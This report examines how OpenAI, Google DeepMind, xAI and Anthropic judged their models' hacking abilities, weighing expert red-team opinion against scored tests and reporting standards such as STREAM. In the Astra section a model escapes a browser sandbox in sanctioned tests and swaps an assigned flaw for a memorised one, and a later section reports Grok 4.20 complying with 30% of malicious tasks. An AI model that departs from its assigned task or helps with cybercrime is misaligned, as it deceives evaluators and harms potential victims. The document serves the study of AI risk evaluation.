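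### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's description of Astra became more definite in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical. It called its evaluations preliminary and wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the threshold.

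OpenAI's September announcement describes "expert-led assessments" in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks, and went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of the operating system. OpenAI does not make clear whether these were the "expert assessments" it cited in August.

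Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained the experts' role. They were "internal experts at OpenAI", but the company does not give their names, number or backgrounds. OpenAI notes that in most research of this kind, a human chooses where the model should look, contributes ideas and keeps it out of dead ends. Here the experts could only supervise for safety and validate results, and could not give Astra expert knowledge or influence the direction of its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, common research tools and web access, and could use up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task in parallel.

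Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had given it lacked some of the protections in the real product. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it needed no more than 12 hours in total. The 1 September announcement had not mentioned the weaker version of the browser.

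This correction is the clearest example of what the experts contributed. Without it, OpenAI might have declared a hardened browser broken based on a result against an easier target. The browser result therefore involved a little human intervention, because people noticed the problem and set a new goal, though they did not help with the exploit.

Astra's results on automated tests were strong but harder to interpret. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. On Sandbox Bench, a new in-house test built almost entirely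 on unknown flaws, it broke 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

### Two hardened targets and the word "many"

The Critical definition requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI reports two such systems from its expert-led work. The Sandbox Bench targets add to the count of unknown flaws, but they are components, such as programs that read files, that OpenAI would normally protect with further layers of security.

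Irregular's results make the word "many" harder to justify. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges.

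OpenAI does not explain why its own experts saw Astra exploit two hardened targets while Irregular saw it exploit none. The two groups may have tested it on different products or given it different amounts of time, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter description than "hardened". A working exploit shows that the ability exists, even if the model often fails elsewhere. But Astra's failures in Irregular's tests count against the claim that it could exploit many such systems.

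OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is easier to meet than the formal text. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that Astra can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, uses the same phrase. The formal wording is "without human intervention", which is stricter because a person could intervene several times in a 41-hour attack without guiding each step. Astra's exploits probably meet this stricter wording, given the restrictions on the experts. The summary also omits the formal text's phrase "all severity levels", which OpenAI does not discuss in its account of the expert-led tests.

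### How sure the experts had to be

In principle, the experts needed more confidence to keep GPT-5.5 below the Critical threshold than to put GPT-6 Astra over it. One working exploit, which a colleague can run to check, is enough to show that a model can break a hardened browser. To conclude that a model can't, experts must be confident that no better prompt, better tool or larger budget would have succeeded.

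OpenAI's choice of tests suits this difference. GPT-5.5 had outside direction during its campaigns, which makes its failure more persuasive, provided that the direction was good. Astra's success is more persuasive because advice was banned during its campaigns, so the experts could not have supplied the crucial idea.

The standard that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.5 looks less demanding in practice. OpenAI set out to "rule out" Critical, which it cannot do while a credible doubt remains. The partial exploits were a reason for doubt, and in its conclusion, OpenAI cited VulnLMP only as "evidence against" a Critical rating. It did not explain how it had excluded the possibility that a few more days of work, or better software around the model, would have completed one of the partial exploits.

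OpenAI restricted Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical, but did not rate it Critical on that doubt alone. On 7 August it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all its use as an agent. It rated the model Critical only on 1 September. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High simply because it could not rule that level out. Under the same rule, it would have treated Astra as Critical from the first notice.

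The two thresholds can be compared using the probability OpenAI assigns to a model having reached each level. OpenAI rules a level out if that probability is below some value a, and declares that the model has reached it if the probability is above some value b. For Critical, b was higher than a, and Astra fell between them for 25 days. For High, there was no gap in February, because OpenAI applied the rating as soon as the probability exceeded a. OpenAI published neither value for either threshold, and the gap for Critical may simply reflect caution about using the top rating for the first time.

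The gap affected safety less than it might have, because many of the controls were already in place. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

### Did expert judgement decide the verdicts?

If VulnLMP's failure to produce a complete exploit counts as a score, the tests of GPT-5.5 already pointed to a rating below Critical, and the opinions of OpenAI's staff, Irregular and CAISI were compatible with that rating. An expert who thought the partial exploits were nearly finished might have stopped OpenAI from ruling out Critical, but the card includes no such view. VulnLMP was probably the decisive test, since GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on the older ones, which could hardly have justified the lower rating.

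The hands-on work most likely decided Astra's September verdict. If Astra had earned the same automated scores but failed against the browser and the operating system, OpenAI would have been in much the same position as with GPT-5.5, which it had kept below Critical for lack of a complete exploit against a real target. OpenAI might have continued to say that it could not rule Critical out, because the new automated results were strong, but it would have had little basis for saying that Astra met the threshold.

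As with Mythos Preview, much of that work established facts rather than opinions. The experts used judgement when they decided that the first version of the browser was too weak to count, and that the official release and the operating system were properly hardened. Their opinion was deciding evidence on this narrower question, because the same exploits would not have met the definition if the experts had found those two targets poorly hardened. Going from two systems to "many" required weighing the evidence, and OpenAI does not explain how it did this.

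The evidence behind the August warning still cannot be determined. The September documents describe the model in far more detail, but they do not show which results OpenAI had on 7 August or what the experts had told it by then.

### Verdicts on later models

On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High but below Critical. It assessed their hacking ability with its automated tests and describes no expert-led attempts on real software. OpenAI gives these results for the three GPT-6 models:

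| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws only | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser components) | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Verdict | High | High | Critical |

The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on "the totality of the evidence", but the scores would have been enough without any expert opinion. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already placed below Critical, and GPT-6 Luna did worse. GPT-5.5 had saturated earlier tests, but the newer ones were hard enough that a low score was informative again. OpenAI could rank GPT-6 Sol and Luna against Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without asking experts to spend days on each model. It would need experts again for a model that scored close to Astra.

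## Gemini and Grok 4: verdicts below the threshold at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI both judged that their models were not dangerously capable at hacking. Google had set a warning level that obliges it to examine a model more closely, and Gemini models began to reach it in 2025. xAI cited outside testing of Grok 4 but published only the conclusion.

### Google's alert threshold

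Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one capability threshold for hacking, called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this threshold if it gives attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google considers the cyber risk of a model below the threshold acceptable. To release a model that reaches it, Google needs a safety case, which is a documented argument that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

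The alert threshold is lower. Google tests its models at intervals, and the alert is meant to give warning that a model may cross the capability threshold before the next full assessment. Suppose that ability could be measured on a single scale, with the capability threshold at C, and that it could grow by at most g between assessments. The alert level A would then have to satisfy

A ≤ C − g

If progress speeds up, Google must either lower the alert threshold or test more often, and its framework provides for both. The framework does not put a number on either threshold. The alert need not be a test score, because Google may also base it on expert assessments and other information.

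When a model reaches the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the capability threshold and analyses the risk, involving internal and external experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model is far from the capability threshold, Google may instead adjust the alert. That makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but Google itself decides whether it was, even though its own model triggered the alert.

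This wording dates from April 2026, after the first Gemini models had reached the alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the purpose of alert thresholds in the same way. It adds that if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. Google therefore has to justify the lower verdict, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex.

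### Six, then eleven, of the twelve hard challenges

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too. Google measured both with its "key skills" benchmark, 50 CTF challenges that it developed with an unnamed third party. The challenges test reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. Google rates 12 of them hard, which it equates with the level of an experienced professional. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11.

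Google had previously run other CTF challenges, from undergraduate to professional level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it used them mainly to test for a separate threshold on autonomous hacking. By November Google had retired them because they added little to the key skills benchmark. Its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro covers only the uplift threshold.

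The count of 11 includes two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's specialists read the transcripts and counted both because they concluded that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. Without them, the score would have been 9, still well above the 6 of the Gemini 2.5 models, so the specialists' decision probably did not affect whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert.

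The improvement is hard to measure exactly, because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools, including web search, and let it take more steps. It also had 75 attempts at each challenge, compared with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One success counted as solving a challenge, so the score does not measure reliability.

### The closer review of Gemini 3 Pro

Google had expected its hard challenges to become too easy, and had worked with the same third party on 13 new ones. Each simulates a complete multi-stage attack, as a cyber range does. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google called the results preliminary but wrote that they confirmed the model was below the capability threshold.

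If Gemini 3 Pro also had 75 attempts at each new challenge, its failures rule out a success rate above about 4% on any one of them, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's five trials rule out only rates above 45% on the cyber ranges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never breached.

Google also used outside testers, whom it does not name. They tried an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro on realistic attack scenarios and found it faster than human baselines at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and well-defined tool use. It did worse on hard tasks. Google's cybersecurity team judged these findings consistent with its own results.

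Results on the harder challenges, rather than expert judgement, decided the verdict. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, there would still have been a record of failed attacks even if the testers had been more alarmed.

Google says that cybersecurity experts review the results and determine whether a model has reached the threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, this took more judgement than one would expect from its score of 0 out of 13 on the new challenges, because the threshold concerns help to attackers, while the challenges test whether the model can complete an attack alone.

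Google's own threat model shows why the two can differ. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final goal. One or two specialists per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could automate. If phase i costs c_i and a model automates a share a_i of it, the model saves the attacker

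(a_1c_1 + … + a_7c_7) / (c_1 + … + c_7)

of the total cost. Suppose that all seven phases cost the same, and that a model can do four of them completely and the other three not at all. It would fail every end-to-end challenge but still save a skilled attacker 4/7 of the cost, or about 57%. This example is invented. Gemini 3 Pro, however, had just solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on individual skills, so partial help was the more pressing question. Google does not publish its cost estimates or the saving that would count as reaching the threshold.

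For the Gemini 2.5 models, Google reports only that it "confirmed" they were below the threshold. The six unsolved hard challenges may have been enough for that verdict, or experts may have judged that the six solved ones would not help attackers much. Google does not specify which in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

### Later Gemini models

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, according to Google's wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The May and July model cards for two cheaper models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), both state that the new model has no "material increases in performance" relevant to the framework compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

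That was a judgement about which improvements matter, because Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Programming skill is useful for writing exploits, so the comparison alone would have been weak support for the verdict. But because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert, Google ran additional cyber tests on both Flash models and found them below the threshold. Neither card describes these tests or gives their results.

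In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to a separate framework report and gives no count of solved challenges, so it does not show whether scores or expert judgement decided the cyber verdict.

Google explains its verdict on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons much more fully in the same card. Some expert red teamers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested, so Google judged that the model had reached the alert. It placed the model below the capability threshold because average red-teaming scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. Under the framework, expert red teaming could play the same role for cyber risk, but the only results Google gives for reaching the cyber alert, those of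 Gemini 3 Pro, are test scores.

### Grok 4 and the unnamed testers

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August 2025, describes the model's cyber knowledge and exploitation skills as "a significant step up from prior models". Grok 4 answered 79% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly and solved 43% of the 40 Cybench challenges without guidance. xAI had removed its safeguards for these tests, so refusals should not have lowered the scores.

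xAI then wrote that third-party testing showed Grok 4's "end-to-end offensive cyber capabilities" to be "below the level of a human professional". It does not name the tester or say what the model had to attack, which tools it had, how many attempts it made or how the testers measured the human level. The card mentions the UK's AI Security Institute only because xAI ran Cybench with the Institute's open-source software, which does not make the Institute the tester.

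xAI installed filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, but the finding led it to consider its ordinary refusal policy sufficient for hacking. It said current models were "significantly weaker" than human professionals at end-to-end hacking, which is a stronger claim than "below" and covers current models in general rather than Grok 4 alone. The card cites no further evidence for the stronger wording or the broader scope.

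The third-party finding was probably the deciding evidence, since xAI gives the comparison with professionals as its reason. The other cyber results pointed towards greater concern, and if the testers had reported that Grok 4 matched a professional, xAI would have lost its stated case for relying on refusals. But it is impossible to tell whether the finding was an expert judgement. The testers may have formed an opinion by watching the model work, or they may have scored it on a cyber range where they had already timed human professionals.

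### Which professional, on what task?

Whether a model is "below a human professional" depends on both the professional and the task. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to look for weaknesses in their networks, and a researcher who writes browser exploits are both professionals, but each might fail at the other's job. Google's testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at some tasks and weak at hard ones, so it could be above or below the human level depending on which tasks the testers chose.

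Time and cost matter too, because a model might succeed less often than a professional but finish in minutes, and an attacker could run hundreds of copies. The AI Security Institute gave a more useful comparison by estimating that a human expert would need 20 hours for its 32-step network attack, so readers could see both the task and the effort involved. xAI reported a human baseline for biology, with experts scoring 22.1% on a virology test, but none for hacking.

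Even a precise version of the claim that Grok 4 is "below a professional" would leave out much of the risk. A model less skilled than a professional may still be more skilled than a novice, who can then gain by letting it do the work. A professional can also gain by handing over the tasks the model does quickly. The claim is good evidence that Grok 4 could not entirely replace a skilled attacker, but refusals also have to protect against people who need only part of an attack done for them.

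### Later Grok cards

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September. The new model solved 30% of the Cybench challenges, fewer than Grok 4, and xAI left its assessment of autonomous hacking unchanged. It added nothing about the tester or the human baseline.

By April 2026 xAI had stopped comparing its models' cyber results with human baselines. The human baseline column in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is blank for both cyber tests. Outside evaluators examined the model's refusals and its tendency to deceive, but xAI reports no outside test of Grok 4.20's hacking ability. The model solved 53% of Cybench challenges. xAI concluded that it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" and therefore did not substantially increase the risk.

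The score supports the claim that Grok 4.20 was behind the leading models, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated Cybench. But saturation makes the comparison a poor basis for a risk verdict, because a new model could hardly score above the frontier on that test however dangerous it was. xAI also reports cyber results only for the model as a single agent, although users can run it in a multi-agent mode.

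The argument also assumes that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But a weaker model can still add risk if it refuses less often than stronger ones. On AgentHarm, a set of plainly malicious tasks that includes cybercrime, Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time, compared with 14% for Grok 4. The test conditions may have differed, but the increase matters because xAI had relied on refusals as its main protection against hacking.

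xAI based the Grok 4.20 verdict on a score and cites no expert opinion about the model's hacking ability. Grok's Cybench score had risen by ten percentage points since August, but because the standard had changed, the model card doesn't establish whether Grok was still below a human professional.

### What an alert commits a developer to

An advantage of Google's design is that readers can see when a verdict is wrong. Once Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert, Google had to give a reason for keeping it below the capability threshold. Its reason was that the model solved 0 of 13 challenges, a result that could have been different. xAI did not state in advance what result from its testers would have required stronger safeguards.

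But the alert only determines when the closer review begins. The framework does not specify which tests Google must run, whether outside experts must take part, or how many simulated attacks a model must complete to reach the threshold. Google can also change the thresholds. In September 2025 it revised the framework to focus more directly on real-world harm. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the old version, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one. Google attributes the difference to better calibration and kept its safeguards in place.

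The cyber alert also now does little to distinguish between models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash all reached it. The useful information comes from the closer review. That review was easy for Gemini 3 Pro because it failed every new challenge. When a later model completes three or four of them, Google's experts will have to decide whether that is enough help for a serious attacker, and their judgement could determine the verdict.

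## What outsiders can check and repeat

Google's next verdict may depend on how its experts judge a model that completes a few simulated attacks. Outsiders can assess that judgement only if they know how the experts reached it. The table below shows what developers disclosed about the hands-on testing and expert opinion behind eight earlier verdicts. It omits the scored tests. "Not stated" means the developer's account of the experts' work does not include the item. The entry for GPT-5.3-Codex concerns long-range autonomy, because OpenAI relied on experts more for that finding than for the High rating.

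| Model | Who judged | How many | Time spent | Version and safeguards | Tasks | Criteria | Findings released | Dissent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Red teamers", employer not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Half a sentence | Not stated | Cannot yet "substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophic events" |
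| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's testers; CAISI and partners | Not stated | One week of access for CAISI; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Described only in general terms | Not stated | Impressions and one example | Not stated | No cyber threshold; released with extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Named Anthropic researchers; outside contractors | A small team; contractors not stated | Several weeks | Safeguards not stated | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software | None stated for the release decision | Details of patched flaws, hashes for some others | Not stated | No cyber threshold; access restricted |
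| GPT-5.3-Codex (autonomy) | Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No robust test or threshold | Conclusion only | Not stated | Had not demonstrated long-range autonomy |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI staff, Irregular, CAISI | Not stated | Campaigns of several days; experts' hours not stated | Not stated | Attacks on hardened software, number not stated | Critical definition; a verifier had to confirm exploits | Summary of the best runs | Not stated | Below Critical |
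| GPT-6 Astra | Internal OpenAI experts | Not stated | 41 hours of model time on the browser, up to 12 on the operating system; experts' hours not stated | Safeguards not stated | One browser, one operating system | Critical definition, with "many" left open | Summary with running times | Not stated | Meets Critical |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unnamed outside testers; Google's security team | Not stated | Not stated | Earlier, similar version; safeguards not stated | Realistic attack scenarios, number not stated | Not stated | Summary of strengths and weaknesses | Not stated | Alert reached, capability threshold not reached |
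| Grok 4 | Unnamed third party | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Human professional", undefined | Conclusion only | Not stated | "Below the level of a human professional" |

Mythos Preview has the fullest entry because the researchers signed a long post about how they had searched for flaws. No developer reports whether its experts all agreed.

Developers disclose much more about their scored tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the hacking tools the model had and reports that staff checked for refusals and found they had not lowered its scores. For CyberGym, it gives the size of the context window, the number of times the model could summarise its work and start afresh, and the average cost per attempt in the 30-attempt runs, which was $1.53. Another laboratory with access to the model could set up much the same test.

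Even an informal observation in that card is more detailed than the red teamers' feedback. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "anecdotally" seemed better at sorting software crashes by severity. In its example, the model had to sort 197 crashes, which would take a person 1.5 to 10 days. The model spent about three hours improving its method over roughly 30 rounds, then picked out six promising candidates. This is one anecdote, but a specialist can see what the model did and how long it took.

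### Why details are missing

Some details should stay inside the affected company because they would help attackers, such as a working exploit for an unpatched flaw or a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Once users have the patch for a particular flaw, this reason for withholding its details no longer applies. In a two-week project with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. After one of them was patched, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, explained step by step how the model had exploited it.

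Other details have commercial value. A private set of challenges is expensive to build, and a developer may not want rivals to copy it or the software it puts around the model. Testing companies also have methods to protect. Publishing challenges can also make them useless as tests, because later models may train on the solutions. It is therefore often hard to separate the commercial reason for keeping challenges private from the scientific one.

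Red teamers may never have written down the remaining details. A red teamer can try a model for an afternoon and tell a colleague that it gets lost after the first break-in, without keeping a log or counting the attempts. Release schedules make this more likely. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that many teams conduct and review such tests under intense time pressure.

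These gaps look the same to readers but have different remedies. A developer can show exploit details or private challenges to a trusted outsider, but not notes that the experts never took. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in the model report. Anthropic did part of this for Claude Opus 4.5, promising CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report. Anthropic's summary of their testing includes no findings from either body on cyber risk.

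### How far the case for withholding reaches

Security concerns justify withholding exploits and, to a lesser extent, methods, but they hardly justify withholding the number of experts or the hours they worked. If a successful attack took experts 400 hours, an attacker might be able to estimate how much time a criminal would need. But OpenAI published how long Astra took to break a browser, which is more useful to an attacker than the number of people who supervised Astra.

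Developers have also released such figures for other kinds of red teaming. OpenAI reported the hours that red teamers spent on GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's original GPT-5 system card described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers. People who break into software for a living may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a developer can withhold their names and still report how many experts took part and what experience they had.

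Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have separate headings for expert red teaming on biological risk. The Opus 4.5 card has no such heading in its cyber section. Anthropic may have had to document its biological findings more carefully because its policy had formal thresholds for biological weapons and none for hacking. Secrecy is less likely to be the main explanation, because details about biological weapons are at least as sensitive as details about hacking.

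Commercial reasons justify withholding most of a private test, but not all of it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) argue that publishing a single example question would preserve many of the benefits of privacy and still show outsiders what the test requires. A developer could do the same for red teaming by describing one attempted attack, with the target disguised if necessary.

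OpenAI's policy seems to require it to publish more than it has. In a passage that McCaslin and colleagues quote, the company promised to publish its reasoning for each deployment decision and any other context "decisive in the decision to deploy". If experts' opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy allowed OpenAI to release it without further safeguards, that opinion was arguably decisive, so OpenAI should have published the basis for it.

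### What it would take to repeat a judgement

Outsiders can check a single finding by running the exploit. A second team can check an overall judgement about a model only by repeating the work under the same conditions and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion.

To repeat a red-team test, an outsider would need the same snapshot of the model with the same safeguards on or off. Developers often test several versions before release, and Google's outside testers had an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. To meet the STREAM standard fully, a developer that tested only another version must estimate how that version's abilities differ from those of the released model. The developer must also describe any attempts to get round the safeguards, including how thorough those attempts were.

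The second team would need the same tools and budget, including working time, computing power and number of attempts. If it had twice as long and found the model more dangerous, nobody could tell whether it disagreed with the first team or had got further because of the extra time. It should also not know what the first team concluded, because people who have heard that a model "struggles with hard tasks" may give up on those tasks sooner.

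Finally, the developer would have to state in advance how it will combine the experts' opinions. Suppose that five experts test a model and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting that it has crossed the threshold. If one such report is enough to raise the verdict, the chance that the developer raises it is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the rule requires a majority of the five, the chance falls to about 6%. The same expert opinions can therefore lead to opposite verdicts depending on the rule, and no developer in the table published the one it used.

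McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a rule for biological weapons. Before testing, the developer tells two government institutes that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that more than half of an expert panel considers stronger safeguards necessary. The others concern benchmark scores, how much the model helps novices, red teamers' success in getting past the safeguards, and internal assessments of threat scenarios. The rule gives expert opinion a fixed weight, so readers can work out afterwards whether it was the deciding evidence.

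A published report would not be enough for outsiders to repeat the tests in full, because they may not have access to the model version the experts used. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this. A second team would need the developer's permission and would probably have to work on the developer's systems.

Reed and colleagues used much of this procedure when they graded model reports, a task they said unavoidably involved subjective judgement. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the differences and took a majority vote when they could not agree. They also sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before making the grades final. Judging a model's hacking ability takes far longer than grading a document, but a developer could still have two red teamers write separate conclusions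 before they talk to each other.

### How close the cases came

The ExploitBench team verified Anthropic's results from the transcripts, which is close to repeating a scored test. Anthropic's contractors similarly checked individual opinions by reviewing the severity of flaws that Mythos Preview had reported. Neither check covered the judgement that the public should not have the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute provided the most useful separate tests. It published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under its own name and drew a limited conclusion about what the models could do. It did not judge whether OpenAI was right to keep GPT-5.5 below Critical or whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview, so its findings are only indirect evidence about those decisions.

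CAISI's experts did hands-on work more like the developers' own, but readers learned of it through OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, whose contents the developers chose.

Irregular's published opinion of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the closest thing to a second verdict on that model. But the opinion was not independent of the scores, and Irregular did not say how many staff or hours its "qualitative assessment" involved.

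The Astra assessment shows why repeating a test under the same conditions would be useful. OpenAI's experts and Irregular got conflicting results on hardened software. If they had used the same targets and time limits, those results would have shown how much the outcome depended on who did the testing.

Anthropic made a later verdict easier to check by relying on scored tests. It used five tests and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges to rank Claude Opus 5 above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Mythos 5 in cyber capability. It found that Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though it had improved at finding them. Outsiders can at least run ExploitBench or ExploitGym on the models they have access to and see whether the ranking holds.

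### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM is the most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but not red teaming or trials of how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues thought extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but no cyber version seems to have followed.

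Some of its criteria apply to qualitative judgement because they concern the overall conclusion rather than a particular test. For full marks, a developer must explain how much each source of evidence contributed, including red teaming and expert consultation. It must also say what evidence would have changed the conclusion, whether it registered this beforehand, and how long staff had to consider the results. Finally, it must describe any notable disagreements and how it dealt with them, or say that there were none, which would remove the ambiguity in the table's column on dissent.

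Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong, and none fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's ability. The reports predate the standard and concern a different risk, so these results don't measure how well developers report cyber judgements. Reed and colleagues had also chosen relatively detailed reports.

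In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format in which models had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but a reader who did not know that a harder one existed could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better. An expert's impression is even harder to check because it gives readers no test format to compare.

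The cyber-specific guidance is looser. The Frontier Model Forum lists red-team exercises among the recognised methods and calls for shared red-teaming methodologies, but it sets no rule for how developers should report experts' opinions. Its appendix lists 44 public cyber evaluations and marks only two as including red-team exercises. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations should be clear and ideally open to inspection. Those requirements suit scored tests better than a red teamer's impression, which has no scoring method to publish.

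Safety frameworks can also be vague about outside checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 10% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests, because outside experts had only a supplementary role and the provider did not describe their methods or the expertise required. It gave the same provider 25% for sharing results, because the only results the provider had committed to publishing were its scores on public benchmarks.

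### Do the reports support their conclusions?

McCaslin and colleagues argue that model reports often look like scientific papers but do not meet the standards of evidence that make science credible. They stress that STREAM is for assessing reporting, not the quality of the tests or conclusions. A developer could therefore reach the right verdict for good reasons but publish too little for others to see those reasons.

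In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model at AI Safety Level 3. But he thought the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Claude Opus 5. He worried about future cases that are less clear, where the company would have to rely on the process for the answer.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies are often best placed to interpret their own results, because they have the full context of the model and the tests. That is a good reason to take an expert's conclusion seriously even when the published evidence is thin, but a weaker reason to leave out the number of experts or whether any of them disagreed, since outsiders need those facts to decide how much weight to give the conclusion. Anthropic has admitted that its conclusions increasingly rest on subjective judgements, but its cyber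 sections do not yet report more fully how its experts reached them.

### Legal duties

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code explicitly covers qualitative work: it includes red teaming among its evaluation methods and calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities. Signatories that develop the most capable models must also use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. A template framework by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and independent external assessors.

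Under the Code, developers send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The Office could therefore ask who the red teamers were and what they did without the public learning the answers.

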